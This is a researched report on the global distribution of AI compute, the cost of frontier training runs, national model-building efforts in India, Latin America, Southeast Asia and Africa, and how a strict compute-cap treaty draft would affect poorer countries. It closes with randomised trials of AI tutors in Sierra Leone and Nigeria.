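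Lehdonvirta and colleagues write that all low-income and lower-middle-income countries lie in the desert, but their table puts India in the top group because a single region there offered A100s. The method records whether a region offers a chip, not how many it has, so a region with a few hundred A100s counts the same as one with tens of thousands. A thousand A100s, each about a third as fast as an H100, would need three months for a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the ceiling in the strictest treaty draft. They would need more than 160 years for a run of 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a reasonable guess for a large one today.

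None of the ten experts the researchers interviewed could or would say how many chips each region has, because cloud companies keep the numbers secret. The experts generally agreed that American regions have more of any given chip, so the census probably understates how unequally chips are distributed around the world.

The interviews also suggest why the most advanced chips are in so few places. American export controls explain why China has older chips, but not why Brazil does. A developer in Brazil can send a training job to the United States and lose very little speed. Few customers train large models, so in one expert's words "there's no point spreading the capacity everywhere". Users do notice delays in inference, which gives companies a reason to put older chips closer to them. If this explanation is right, the concentration may not fade as the technology matures.

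A 2025 update covered nine companies and found 225 regions, 132 of them with AI chips, according to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*. ITPro reports that 33 countries have AI chips and that 24 of them can support training. Deloitte, a consultancy, cites the same research but gives the figures as 34 and 24. Some of the increase from the earlier counts of 30 and 17 may come from including more companies. The OECD's *The geography of AI compute* describes the same method and warns against treating the results as a score, since a country may sensibly choose to rent capacity abroad.

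### Shares of the world's compute

The research group Epoch AI measures how much compute each country gets. Factories in Taiwan package nearly all advanced AI chips, so customs records give a good idea of where the chips go. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72 percent of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, including the chips China makes itself. The American share rose to 78 percent in the first half of 2026, according to the Taiwanese news report *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026). China has about 18 percent of the chips by number, but many of them are slower.

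That leaves about 18 percent of the compute for the other 6.4 billion or so people, and part of that goes to Europe, Japan and the Gulf states. Per person, the United States has received about 75 times as much compute as these other countries. Compute is far more unequally distributed than carbon dioxide emissions, of which the average Australian produces about seven times as much as the average Indian.

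Customs records can miss re-exported chips, but a survey using a different method produced similar results. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) put the American share of AI supercomputer performance at about 75 percent and the Chinese share at 15 percent. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, estimates that global computing capacity has grown by a factor of 3.3 a year since 2022, so a country has to more than triple its capacity every year to keep its share.

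Records of finished models show how developers have used their chips. *Dror Poleg's Data Dashboard* adds up the estimated training compute of the frontier models in Epoch AI's database of notable models, and the United States and China account for nearly all of it. The database is selective, so it may miss lesser-known models from other countries, but a frontier model from one of them would be hard to overlook.

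Ownership is even more concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. A data centre in São Paulo may belong to an American company and run on American chips, so the Oxford update (its abstract appears on a Chinese website as *人工智能计算主权*, "AI compute sovereignty") covers who owns each country's data centres and who made the chips, as well as how much compute the country has. Deloitte expects the share of AI compute managed by companies from outside the United States and China to rise from 10 percent to only 20 percent by 2030.

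### What a census of clouds misses

The Oxford census could not cover computers that companies keep for their own use, such as the clusters on which Meta trained its early Llama models. It also left out Google's own AI chips, which are probably a large part of the world total. Both omissions make the American lead look smaller than it is.

The largest publicly known government machine in May 2025 was El Capitan at Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. Epoch AI's *AI Supercomputers* estimates that it had less than a quarter of the performance of the largest company machine. Outsiders can't count secret military sites. A poorer nation would have trouble hiding a large one because it would have to import the chips, but large-scale smuggling does happen. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought chips equivalent to between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s into China through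 2025. Its middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total compute.

For poorer countries, the most important omission from these measurements is rented foreign computing capacity. American rules generally allow Chinese customers to rent chips outside China, and Epoch AI leaves this out of its smuggling estimates. The Russian trade site ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, puts China's rented foreign compute at the equivalent of a million H100s this year and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. That would increase the compute China had at home at the end of 2025 by about half.

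Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that most frontier developers don't own the chips they use. Anthropic, for example, uses SpaceX's Colossus 1. A Brazilian company with enough money could also rent chips to train a model, even though Brazil is in the Compute South. But it would have to rent them from a foreign owner, whose government could stop the deal.

### Horinger and Colossus 2

China has money, engineers and plenty of electricity, so its position shows how much chips matter. Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of the country's largest AI data centres. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, estimated its capacity from satellite images. They counted the cooling units on each building and calculated how much heat the units could remove, then used that to estimate how much power the computers inside could use.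 They excluded one zone with too little cooling for powerful AI chips. They used blurred fan blades and what looked like water vapour above the cooling towers to help identify which buildings were running.

Huawei's sales figures suggest that Horinger has about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs, each about three-quarters as fast as an H100, and 8,000 chips of an older type. Their combined capacity is estimated to equal that of 81,000 H100s, with a 90 percent range of 36,000 to 141,000. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world, has about 14 times the capacity of the central estimate, and about eight times that of the top of the range.

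Huawei's Horinger site has cost about $6.4 billion so far, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, which projects that it will have the equivalent of 141,000 H100s by early 2028. Epoch AI also reports that the record for the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

Z.ai's data centre may be a better site for the comparison than Horinger. The Chinese developer has built a one-gigawatt site using only Chinese chips and has switched part of it on, according to Tom's Hardware's *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center*, which draws on a Bloomberg story based on one unnamed person. If the whole gigawatt went to chips as efficient as Horinger's, the finished site would match about 480,000 H100s, six times Horinger's capacity but less than half of Colossus 2's.

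China has difficulty making enough chips. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) expect Huawei to produce about 1/25 as much AI compute as Nvidia, and they attribute much of the gap to export controls. These controls are themselves a limit on China's AI that China never agreed to.

China can train very good models despite its lack of capacity. At the useful speed assumed earlier, 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second for each H100, Horinger could repeat the training run for DeepSeek-V3 in about 26 hours. But China has fewer chips left over for experiments, larger runs and serving users.

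### What a frontier run costs

Developers rarely publish what their latest models cost to train, so outsiders have to estimate it. Colossus 2 has the equivalent of about 1.13 million H100s. At the earlier assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, using the whole site for 90 days would cost

1.13 million × 2,160 hours × $2 ≈ $4.9 billion

and deliver about 3.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. A company would seldom give a whole site to one run, because it needs chips for experiments and customers as well. A fifth of the site for the same period costs about $1 billion and delivers 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The real figure could easily be several times higher or lower, but $1 billion is a convenient one to work with.

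The cost of the largest training runs is rising steeply. Sam Altman said in 2023 that training GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million. In November 2025 Epoch AI projected that, if trends held, the largest run two years later could use the equivalent of 2.5 million H100s. Renting that many for 90 days would cost almost $11 billion at the same rent, though rents should fall as chips improve.

The table compares a $1 billion run with rounded figures for government and research spending in three countries.

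| | Government spending per year | $1 billion as a share | Research spending per year, public and private | $1 billion as a share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malawi (low income) | about $5 billion | 20% | very small | – |
| India (lower-middle income) | about $600 billion | 0.2% | about $17 billion | 6% |
| Brazil (upper-middle income) | over $400 billion | 0.2% | about $25 billion | 4% |

The government figures for India and Brazil cover only central government, and Brazil's excludes debt payments. Malawi's figure depends on the official exchange rate and would be much smaller at the street rate. Malawi cannot afford a frontier training run. India or Brazil could, but the rest of their research would suffer badly, and the resulting model would be out of date within a year or two. Buying the hardware would cost far more than a single run. A fifth of Colossus 2 is about 227,000 H100s, which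 would cost $7 billion at the 2025 price, not including buildings. The chips may also be unavailable, since demand for AI chips exceeds supply, as Epoch AI's *Topic Overview* (2026) explains.

### How soon a frontier result becomes affordable

A poorer country can also wait. On the estimate that Scher and colleagues use, the compute needed to reach a fixed level of ability falls threefold each year. If the price of compute stays the same, the wait until a result that costs $1 billion today fits within a smaller budget is

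years = ln($1 billion ÷ budget) ÷ ln 3.

| Computing budget | Wait |
|---|---|
| $100 million | 2.1 years |
| $10 million | 4.2 years |
| $1 million | 6.3 years |

The amount in the top row is less than 1 percent of what India or Brazil spends on research in a year. By this estimate, either country could train a model as good as today's frontier model by early 2029 with little strain on its budget. By 2033, even Malawi could afford the computing. Cheaper chips would shorten these waits, but secrecy would lengthen them because some of the savings come from methods that the leading companies don't publish. Some of those methods may also help less in small training runs than in large ones.

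The frontier keeps moving in the meantime. Suppose the leaders' largest runs grow 3.3 times a year, in line with the growth of the world's compute, and that the leaders benefit from the same threefold savings. Their effective compute, meaning compute adjusted for better methods, then grows about tenfold a year. A country with a fixed budget gets only the threefold savings. It needs two years to gain what the leaders gain in one, since 3 × 3 is nearly 10. With $100 million it is about one year behind today, and the gap widens by half a year every year:

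lag after t years ≈ 1 + 0.5 × t years.

After five years, it would be about three and a half years behind, even though its own models would have more than 200 times as much effective compute as at the start. A clinic in Malawi would care about that growth, because a model that can answer its questions is useful however good the best one is. A Brazilian company trying to sell a general model abroad would care more about the lag.

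The leaders can't keep expanding their training runs at this rate indefinitely. If runs keep growing 3.3 times a year, one that costs $1 billion now would grow to about $119 billion in four years at current rental prices. When the leaders slow down, whether because of a treaty or a lack of money, countries with small budgets start to catch up, unless a research ban has also stopped the yearly savings.

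### A coal plant for comparison

Malawi planned for years to build a 300-megawatt coal power station at Kam'mwamba, with a Chinese loan covering most of the cost. New coal plants cost very roughly $2 million per megawatt, so this one would cost about $600 million. It would burn around 750,000 tonnes of coal a year, which would cost $75 million at $100 a tonne. This is a huge project for a country as poor as Malawi, but lenders and contractors know how to handle projects of this kind.

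Companies in China, India, Japan, Europe and the United States have sold boilers and turbines for coal-fired power plants, and a contractor can build a plant and train local people to run it. Many countries export coal. A plant also doesn't have to be the world's best to be useful. The technology has changed slowly enough that one built to a 1990 design can still light homes and run mills.

Frontier AI depends on a much smaller set of suppliers. Almost all of the computing power behind AI models comes from one chip foundry in Taiwan, according to Stanford University's AI institute (Stanford HAI, 2026). *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) divides the supply chain into 137 elements that a country might host. Some poorer countries already take part. Vietnam hosts four of the elements, including chip assembly and testing, though Vietnamese firms are linked to only one. Vietnam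 could therefore lose factory work under a treaty that limited chip production, even if it never trained a large model.

The power needs alone would rule Malawi out. Epoch AI estimates that Microsoft's planned Fairwater site in Wisconsin would need 2,263 megawatts for its computers, which is more than seven times the capacity of the Kam'mwamba plant and several times Malawi's present generating capacity.

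Coal power was never fully open to every country either. In 2021 China promised to stop building coal plants abroad, which removed the most likely lender for projects like Malawi's. Poor countries already depended on foreign finance and equipment to industrialize, but they had several possible sources for both.

For smaller models, however, the chips cost far less than the power station. A 90-day run of 10²⁴ FLOP needs $10 million of chips, a sixtieth of the station's price. Renting the chips would cost even less, though perhaps a few times the earlier estimate of $1.4 million, since Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country since 2019* (2026) puts the cost of runs a tenth that size at hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. A treaty that banned runs of this size would, like a limit on coal, forbid something that many middle-income countries could otherwise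 do.

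## Countries that have tried to build their own models

Chinese companies make the best open-weight models, and China still counts as a developing country under the climate convention. So at least one country outside the rich world has built an industry in general AI. Governments and companies in India, Latin America, Southeast Asia and Africa have tried to do the same with far less money, and their results give some idea of how much opportunity for industrial development restraint could take away.

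### What China had to start with

DeepSeek, the Chinese company that trained DeepSeek-V3, grew out of High-Flyer, a hedge fund that had bought about 10,000 Nvidia chips before the United States restricted chip sales to China in 2022. The company put the rental cost of the model's final training run at $5.6 million, excluding salaries and earlier experiments. Dozens of governments could afford that, but few have an economy like China's to draw on.

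China spends about $500 billion a year on research, roughly thirty times as much as India. Its government blocks Google, and OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT there, so Chinese companies face little foreign competition for hundreds of millions of users. They can also buy Chinese-made AI chips, though not enough of them. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) treats China as the exception among the countries it studies. China holds nearly 70 percent of the world's AI patents, though this figure overstates its strength because Chinese policy has long rewarded filing patents. It also employs many AI researchers, while many other countries lose theirs to better-paying employers abroad.

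Private investors put $12.4 billion into Chinese AI in 2025 and $285.9 billion into American AI, according to Stanford figures that Cai and Guan (2026) cite in *The Differentiated Global South*. These totals exclude what the Chinese state and companies such as Alibaba spend from their own budgets, so the real gap is smaller. Still, Chinese developers have stayed within months of the frontier with much less money than their American rivals.

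India has the population and the engineers, but it lets American services compete for its users and imports its AI chips. Malawi has none of China's advantages. China's success is good evidence that a very large middle-income economy with its own technology companies can build models near the frontier, but it is almost no evidence about whether a small, poor one can. The strictest draft treaty gives China a veto, so China would also have little use for an equity claim under it.

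### India's subsidised programme

India's cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024 with a budget of ₹10,372 crore over five years, or about $1.15 billion at 90 rupees to the dollar. Sahdev (2026), in *Why India’s AI mission is funding the wrong half*, reports that the mission has made more than 38,000 AI chips available to Indian start-ups and researchers at about ₹65 (70 cents) an hour. Private companies supply the chips and the state pays part of the rent. Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026) lists the makers as Nvidia, Intel, AMD, Amazon and Google, all American companies.

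By August 2026 India's government had chosen 20 proposals for domestic general-purpose models, 12 large and eight small, according to *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026). One of the models already running, Param2 from the publicly funded BharatGen project, has 17 billion parameters and covers English and India's 22 officially listed languages. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026) describes a smaller model with 2.5 billion parameters, whose training text is 58 percent Tamil.

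The best-known builder is Sarvam AI, a start-up in Bengaluru. It trained two models, with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters, from scratch in India on the mission's chips and published the weights of both. The company's *Open-Sourcing Sarvam 30B and 105B* says the training text covered computer code, mathematics, web pages and specialised subjects, with a large share in the ten most spoken Indian languages. Some of the text was synthetic, meaning other models wrote it.

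PIB's *Sarvam AI Powering a Made-in-India AI Revolution* (2026), a release from the Indian government's press office, values the state's support for Sarvam at ₹246.72 crore, or about $27 million. Pratyush Kumar, a Sarvam co-founder, says none of the money came to the company directly. By his account, reported in Kanchwala's *India's Sarvam AI Launches Upgraded 105B Model*, about 20 start-ups got a 40 percent discount on chips and the cloud companies received the subsidy. Under a plan described in Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam*, the government may take a stake of 1 to 2 percent in return for the discounted computing. At Sarvam's valuation of $1.5 billion, that stake would be worth $15 million to $30 million, about as much as the support.

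The 105-billion-parameter model does well for its price. In Sarvam's comparison with larger models from mid-2025, it scored 88 percent on competition mathematics problems, slightly ahead of DeepSeek's R1. On a test of repairing real software, it scored 45 percent, against 58 for R1 and 67 for Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet. Sarvam released an improved version on 22 November 2026. Kanchwala cites results in which this version matched Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite across eight tests of conversational work, at less than a fifth of the price. Flash-Lite belongs to Google's cheapest class of models, so India's best home-trained model competes at the bottom of the market.

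Sarvam uses the larger model in its own assistant, Indus, and the smaller one in a service that lets businesses answer customers by voice. PIB says Sarvam's conversational products have handled more than 100 million interactions, a figure from the company's website, and lists the authority that runs India's identity-number system among its partners. Some people evidently use Sarvam's models, whereas many national projects can't show that anyone uses theirs.

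### How close India's largest model comes to the ceiling

Sarvam's larger model is a mixture of experts, a network divided into many parts of which only a few work on any one token. Of its 105 billion parameters, about 10.3 billion are active at a time. The rule of thumb for training compute uses the active number, and Sarvam trained the model on 12 trillion tokens, so the estimate is

6 × (10.3 × 10⁹) × (12 × 10¹²) ≈ 7.4 × 10²³ FLOP.

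That is about three-quarters of 10²⁴ FLOP, the ceiling in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty. The estimate leaves out later stages, in which the model practised tasks and learned from its scores. These could have brought the total close to the ceiling or past it.

At the speed and rental price assumed earlier, the main training run would take about 515,000 H100-hours and cost roughly $1 million. Even if Sarvam used its chips much less efficiently, that run would account for a small part of the $27 million in support. Experiments, failed attempts and other models use up the rest, so a country that budgets only for its main run will budget far too little.

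The draft would have allowed Sarvam to train this model only with the inspectors' approval, and it would forbid the next one. Kanchwala reports in *Sarvam Bets Big On India's AI Future With Trillion-Parameter Model* that Sarvam has announced plans for a model with more than a trillion parameters. If 32 billion of them were active, as in the first trillion-parameter model from the Chinese company Moonshot, training on another 12 trillion tokens would take 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than twice the ceiling. A treaty with a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP would not affect the plan. India has a real industrial path, but the strictest draft would stop its progress very close to the current level.

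### Latam-GPT and the limits of adaptation

Chile's National Center for Artificial Intelligence, CENIA, coordinated more than sixty institutions to build Latam-GPT, which Chile's president launched in February 2026. IntelliNews' *Chile launches Latam-GPT in push for regional AI sovereignty* describes it as a public good that governments, universities and companies can build on. The World Bank classifies Chile as a high-income country, but most of the region the model is meant to serve is middle-income.

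Latam-GPT had a very small budget. Mexico Business News' *Chile Launches Latam GPT in 2025, Matching ChatGPT 3.5 Power* puts CENIA's investment at $550,000, with additional money from a regional development bank and $5 million from a Chilean university for a supercomputer. Particle.news' *Chile Launches Latam-GPT, Open-Source AI Model Built for Latin America* reports that the team trained the first version on Amazon's cloud because the supercomputer was not yet available.

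With so little money, the team adapted Llama 3.1, an open-weight model with 70 billion parameters from the American company Meta. It trained the model further on about 230 billion words of Spanish, Portuguese and Indigenous-language text that it had permission to use. The weights appeared in 2026 as *Llama-3.1-70B-LatamGPT-SFT-1.0*, a name that starts with "Llama" because Meta's licence requires this of models built from Llama.

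CENIA published Latam-GPT's weights in June without test results, so Vladimir Araujo, a researcher who had worked on the same kind of training, tested the model himself. In *What LatamGPT Knows (and Doesn’t)*, he compared it with Meta's own finished version of Llama 3.1 and with two newer, smaller open models, Google's Gemma 4 and Alibaba's Qwen3.6. All the questions were in Spanish, and another model judged the answers to the two cultural tests.

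| Test (percent correct) | Latam-GPT | Llama 3.1 | Gemma 4 | Qwen3.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latin American culture, 104,847 questions | 39.5 | 37.6 | 31.3 | 27.1 |
| Latin American culture, 500 questions reviewed by people | 54.2 | 51.6 | 67.0 | 46.0 |
| General academic knowledge and reasoning | 45.8 | 61.5 | 82.9 | 77.8 |
| School mathematics | 78.8 | 88.8 | 90.8 | 86.8 |

Latam-GPT gained two or three percentage points on tests of regional culture and lost sixteen on general knowledge. CENIA made the larger cultural test in the same project as the model, so the test may favour the kind of text the model was trained on. Araujo suspects the loss comes from catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses old abilities as it learns new material. He cannot confirm this without an intermediate version that CENIA has not released, and he ran nearly all the tests only once.

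Adapting existing models has worked better elsewhere, and has cost less. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026) surveys models for Portuguese, including several that Brazilian researchers adapted from Llama and Gemma. One of these, Curió-Edu, was trained on about 20 billion tokens of educational and scientific text and beat its sibling trained on 150 billion tokens of general text, which shows how much the choice of text matters. Another Brazilian model, GAIA, is a Gemma model with 4 billion parameters that was trained on 13 billion more tokens. By the rule of thumb, that additional training takes about 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or some $430 of computing.

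Few people seem to rely on Latam-GPT yet. Brookings' *Latam-GPT and the search for AI sovereignty* (2025) mentions several Chilean municipalities testing it to reduce school dropout and improve health services. Wider use is difficult, according to the same commentary, because developers will build on the model only if people switch to it, and people will switch only if it works better than what they have.

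### Singapore's change of method and Africa's small models

Southeast Asia's main regional model, SEA-LION, comes from a rich country. AI Singapore, a government-funded programme, trained the first version from scratch in 2023, with 7 billion parameters and nearly a trillion tokens, on chips rented from Amazon. Singapore then committed 70 million Singapore dollars (about $52 million) to a national language-model programme, but the team still stopped training from scratch and adapted foreign models, first Meta's and then Google's. The latest version starts from Nvidia's Nemotron 3 and adds 150 billion tokens of instructions, code and translated text in Burmese, Khmer, Javanese and other regional languages, according to *SEA-LION-v4.8* (2026). Two Indonesian companies, GoTo and Indosat, have used SEA-LION as a base for their own model, Sahabat-AI. If Singapore finds it better to adapt foreign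 models, most of its neighbours probably would too.

African builders work on a much smaller scale. Lelapa AI, a Johannesburg start-up that had raised $2.5 million from investors, released InkubaLM in 2024. It trained the model from scratch in Swahili, Hausa, Yoruba, isiZulu and isiXhosa, with some English and French, using computing credits from Microsoft. InkubaLM has 0.4 billion parameters and was trained on 2.4 billion tokens. One pass over that text takes about 6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, which a single H100 could do in four hours at the assumed speed. Lelapa sells transcription and translation in African languages to businesses. In 2025 the Nigerian government and a start-up called Awarri released N-ATLaS, which they made by adapting an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to Hausa, Igbo, Yoruba and Nigerian English.

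A shortage of text limits these projects more than a shortage of chips. Sarvam used 5,000 times as many tokens as Lelapa. A treaty that capped compute would not restrict Lelapa's present work, but a ban on research into cheaper training could hurt the company, because its whole business depends on getting more from limited resources.

The table applies the strictest draft to these models as if their builders wanted to train them after it took effect.

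| Model | Starting point | Training tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Under the strictest draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (China) | From scratch | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | Illegal |
| Sarvam 105B (India) | From scratch | 12 trillion | 7.4 × 10²³ | Legal with approval |
| Latam-GPT (Chile and partners) | Llama 3.1 | about 300 billion | 1.3 × 10²³ | Illegal |
| GAIA (Brazil) | Gemma 3 | 13 billion | 3 × 10²⁰ | Legal without approval |
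| InkubaLM (South Africa) | From scratch | 2.4 billion | 6 × 10¹⁸ | Legal without approval |

Latam-GPT took less than a fifth of Sarvam's compute, but it would still be illegal because it exceeds the draft's lower limit of 10²³ FLOP for further training of older models. CENIA could have stayed within that limit by training on a quarter less text, which might not have harmed the model, judging by Araujo's results.

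### Hosting data centres in Malaysia

A country can also earn money from AI by housing other people's chips. Malaysia has done more of this than almost any other middle-income country, mostly in Johor, the state across the strait from Singapore. Singapore paused approvals of new data centres from 2019 to 2022 because they used so much electricity and land, so developers built in Johor instead. Microsoft, Google and the Chinese company ByteDance all use capacity in Malaysia.

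Data centres create few permanent jobs for the money invested. A 100-megawatt site costs very roughly $1 billion to build, excluding chips. It employs a thousand or more people during construction, then perhaps 100 to 200 technicians, guards and managers. Google said in 2024 that its $2 billion investment in Malaysia would support 26,500 jobs by 2030, but that forecast includes jobs in other industries that use its cloud services. Malaysia also earns money from land, building contracts, electricity sales and any taxes left after incentives. The chips' owners collect most of the income from renting them out, and local staff mainly learn skills in power, cooling and networks.

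The demands on power and water are much larger. By 2025 the national utility, Tenaga Nasional, had agreed to supply data centres with about 6 gigawatts once they were complete, in a grid whose record demand was about 20. Water use depends on the cooling. At 1.8 litres per kilowatt-hour, a common figure for cooling by evaporation, a 100-megawatt site running flat out needs

100,000 kW × 24 hours × 1.8 litres ≈ 4.3 million litres a day,

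about as much as 19,000 Malaysians use at home. In 2025 data centres in three states were asking for around 800 million litres a day, several times what the water regulator said it could provide. Other kinds of cooling use less water, usually in exchange for more electricity.

Companies that host computing hardware can go on to build models. YTL, a Malaysian conglomerate, runs Nvidia chips at its own site in Johor and has trained a Malay-language model called ILMU. Sarvam started with models and now plans a 50-megawatt computing centre in Odisha and a 20-megawatt one in Tamil Nadu, according to PIB. For most poorer countries, though, hosting at this scale is nearly as far out of reach as training a model. Cai and Guan count about 260 data centres of any kind in all of Africa, compared with more than 4,400 in the United States.

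If training were capped, Malaysia would lose the customers who rent chips to train large models, but not those who run finished ones. A limit on chip production would hurt Malaysia more, because its next data centre would have no chips.

### Products built on other people's models

Making products with an existing model takes the least capital. In Malawi, the charity Opportunity International used OpenAI's models and the agriculture ministry's handbook to build Ulangizi, which gives farming advice over WhatsApp in Chichewa and English. The local contribution to such work is knowledge of the crops, the language and the officials. The developer pays the model's owner for each question and keeps the rest of its revenue. Its staff learn to test and maintain software but not to train a large model. National statistics rarely separate these jobs from other software work, so nobody has a reliable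 count.

Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan, in *India Wants AI Champions, Where is Its AI Industry?*, think India is missing much of this business despite its large software industry. They describe criminal markets that sell stolen records of companies' conversations with AI services, including passwords and details of bank networks, for about $1,000 a terabyte. Firms that checked the security of AI services would find plenty of customers, and the writers ask why India does not have hundreds of such firms.

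Sarvam itself has moved towards selling other companies' models. In November 2026 it opened Token Factory, a service that runs open-weight models for businesses on chips in India. Business Standard's *Explained* (2026) lists DeepSeek V4 Pro, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and Google's Gemma 4 among the models on offer, alongside Sarvam's own. Deccan Chronicle's *Sarvam Sells Access To Chinese AI Models; Triggers Online Backlash* (2026) reports that many Indians were angry that a company with government support for home-grown AI was selling Chinese models. Kumar replied that Sarvam had bought the service's chips with private money, and that many Indian businesses need their data to stay in the country. The government found no misuse of its support, according to the Hindi newspaper Amar Ujala.

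The episode supports both sides of the argument about national models. Sarvam offered the Chinese models because customers wanted them, which suggests that its own model was not sufficient. But Sarvam could run them cheaply partly because its engineers had learned how while building that model.

### Whether building is worth the money

Vivek Raghavan, another of Sarvam's founders, warned in November that relying on foreign models could make India a "digital colony", in the words of Business Standard's *Foreign AI models can turn India into a digital colony* (2026). He has an obvious interest in saying so, but there is some evidence for the claim about skills, because Sarvam has learned two that someone who only buys answers from abroad has no reason to learn. It wrote its own tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, and says it needs fewer tokens per word than other open ones in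 all 22 official languages, especially small ones such as Santali. Since customers pay by the token, speakers of those languages pay less. Sarvam also rewrote the software that runs its 30-billion model and got three to six times as many answers from each H100 as it did from a comparable Chinese model.

Engineers who adapt and host open models also have a reason to learn how those models work, and might learn most of what building one would teach them for less money. The existing programmes don't show whether this is true. Projects that ran out of money left no model to test, so people can study only the ones that survived. Countries that build models also had more engineers to begin with, so their skills may have led to the programme rather than resulted from it. Separating the two would require a comparison with similar countries that spent the same money on adaptation, and there are no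 good examples. India's experience proves that a lower-middle-income country can train a useful model, but not how much Malawi, or even Nigeria, would gain by trying.

Critics of national models object mainly that they take resources from other work. Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan cite the news site ThePrint's analysis of the mission's computing subsidies up to October 2026. Builders of general models received 83 percent of the ₹12.75 billion the government had committed, while researchers and students received 0.8 percent. Some researchers got only ₹18. Sahdev would spend the money on recording India's languages instead, because companies everywhere are already competing to make computing cheaper and nobody else will collect that data for India. Araujo, in *Local Knowledge at a Price*, makes a similar case for Latin America, where he thinks a good collection of regional text would outlast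 any particular model and could improve all of them.

Foreign companies are also working on Indian languages. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes how Nvidia used Google's Gemma to translate English documents into 22 Indian languages, producing 2.83 trillion tokens that any developer can use. That is almost a quarter as much text as Sarvam used in total. The dataset weakens the case for a national model whose main advantage is fluency. But translating an English document adds no information about Odisha, so Sahdev and Araujo are right that local material would still be worth collecting.

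Sarvam AI's *Sarvam-105B* lists an introductory price of ₹25 per million tokens of output, guaranteed until the end of 2026. At that price, and ignoring the smaller charge for reading questions, the ₹246.72 crore of support would have bought about 70 answers of 1,000 tokens for every person in India. But the whole five-year budget of the IndiaAI Mission is only about 0.2 percent of what the central government spends in a single year, so India can afford both the model and the answers. Its real mistake may be giving researchers so little. The critics are right about a country with Malawi's budget, where $27 million would be about half a percent of all government spending and would buy a model that free ones already surpass.

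A long halt on training that also banned research into cheaper methods would make owning a model worth more than it is today, because a model like Sarvam's would stay competitive for years instead of months. Araujo's objection that a better open model arrives within months holds only while other developers keep training new ones, and Sahdev's point about falling prices depends on chips and methods continuing to improve. A country that had not trained its own model before the halt would have a harder time getting permission to start.

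## Field trials of AI tools in poorer countries

Malawi will mostly use AI that others have trained, so it stands to lose mainly better service from a treaty. Several teams have tested how much general AI benefits its users in poorer countries, mostly in schools and clinics. They ran randomised trials, assigning the tools by lot so that, on average, the two groups differed only in whether they had one.

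### Tutors in Sierra Leone and Nigeria

Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports the most recent large school trial. The trial ran from October to December 2025 in 12 junior secondary schools in Port Loko District, Sierra Leone, with 1,763 pupils. Within each school and year group, the researchers picked half of the mathematics classes at random. Those classes used Google's Gemini chatbot in two of their four weekly lessons for eight weeks, and the others carried on as usual. In the Gemini lessons, a teacher introduced the topic, pupils worked in pairs on a shared tablet or computer, and the teacher then led a discussion. The pupils used a setting that makes Gemini ask questions instead of giving answers, and only about 2 percent of its messages gave a direct solution.

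Pupils in the Gemini classes ended up 0.26 standard deviations ahead in mathematics, enough to move a pupil from the middle of the group to about the 60th percentile. The trial had only 48 classes, so the true effect could plausibly lie anywhere between 0.03 and 0.49.

Stronger pupils gained much more. If z is a pupil's starting score, in standard deviations above or below the average, the estimate is

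gain ≈ 0.26 + 0.20 × z.

A pupil who started one standard deviation above the average gained about 0.45, and one who started one standard deviation below it gained about 0.06. If gains rose in a straight line with starting level, the weakest tenth of pupils gained nothing.

Google was testing its own product, and the Gates Foundation helped pay for the trial. But Google registered its analysis plan in advance, and an outside firm wrote the tests and scored them without knowing which pupils had used Gemini. A more serious concern is that every school had a monitor who charged the devices and dealt with faults. A ministry that bought tablets for the whole country would struggle to provide that.

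An earlier trial in Nigeria used GPT-4, a 2023 model, so its result is now mostly of historical interest. *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025) evaluated a World Bank programme in nine public schools in Benin City. For six weeks in mid-2024, pupils of about 15 stayed after school twice a week to practise English with Microsoft's free Copilot chatbot, in pairs and with a teacher in the room. The 657 pupils randomly selected from 1,328 volunteers scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than the rest on a test of English, digital skills and knowledge of AI, and 0.24 higher on the English part. They also scored 0.21 higher on the school's ordinary English exam, which covered the whole year's work.

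Only 64 percent of the chosen pupils and 50 percent of the others took the final test. De Simone and colleagues corrected for this difference in two ways and still found a benefit, but leaving out the largest school cuts the overall effect from 0.31 to 0.16. The chosen pupils also got up to 18 hours of extra supervised English, while the others got none. The World Bank's *Addressing the learning crisis with generative AI* acknowledges that "we cannot isolate the effect of the chatbot alone." In Sierra Leone, the Gemini lessons replaced ordinary ones, so extra time can't explain the gain there.

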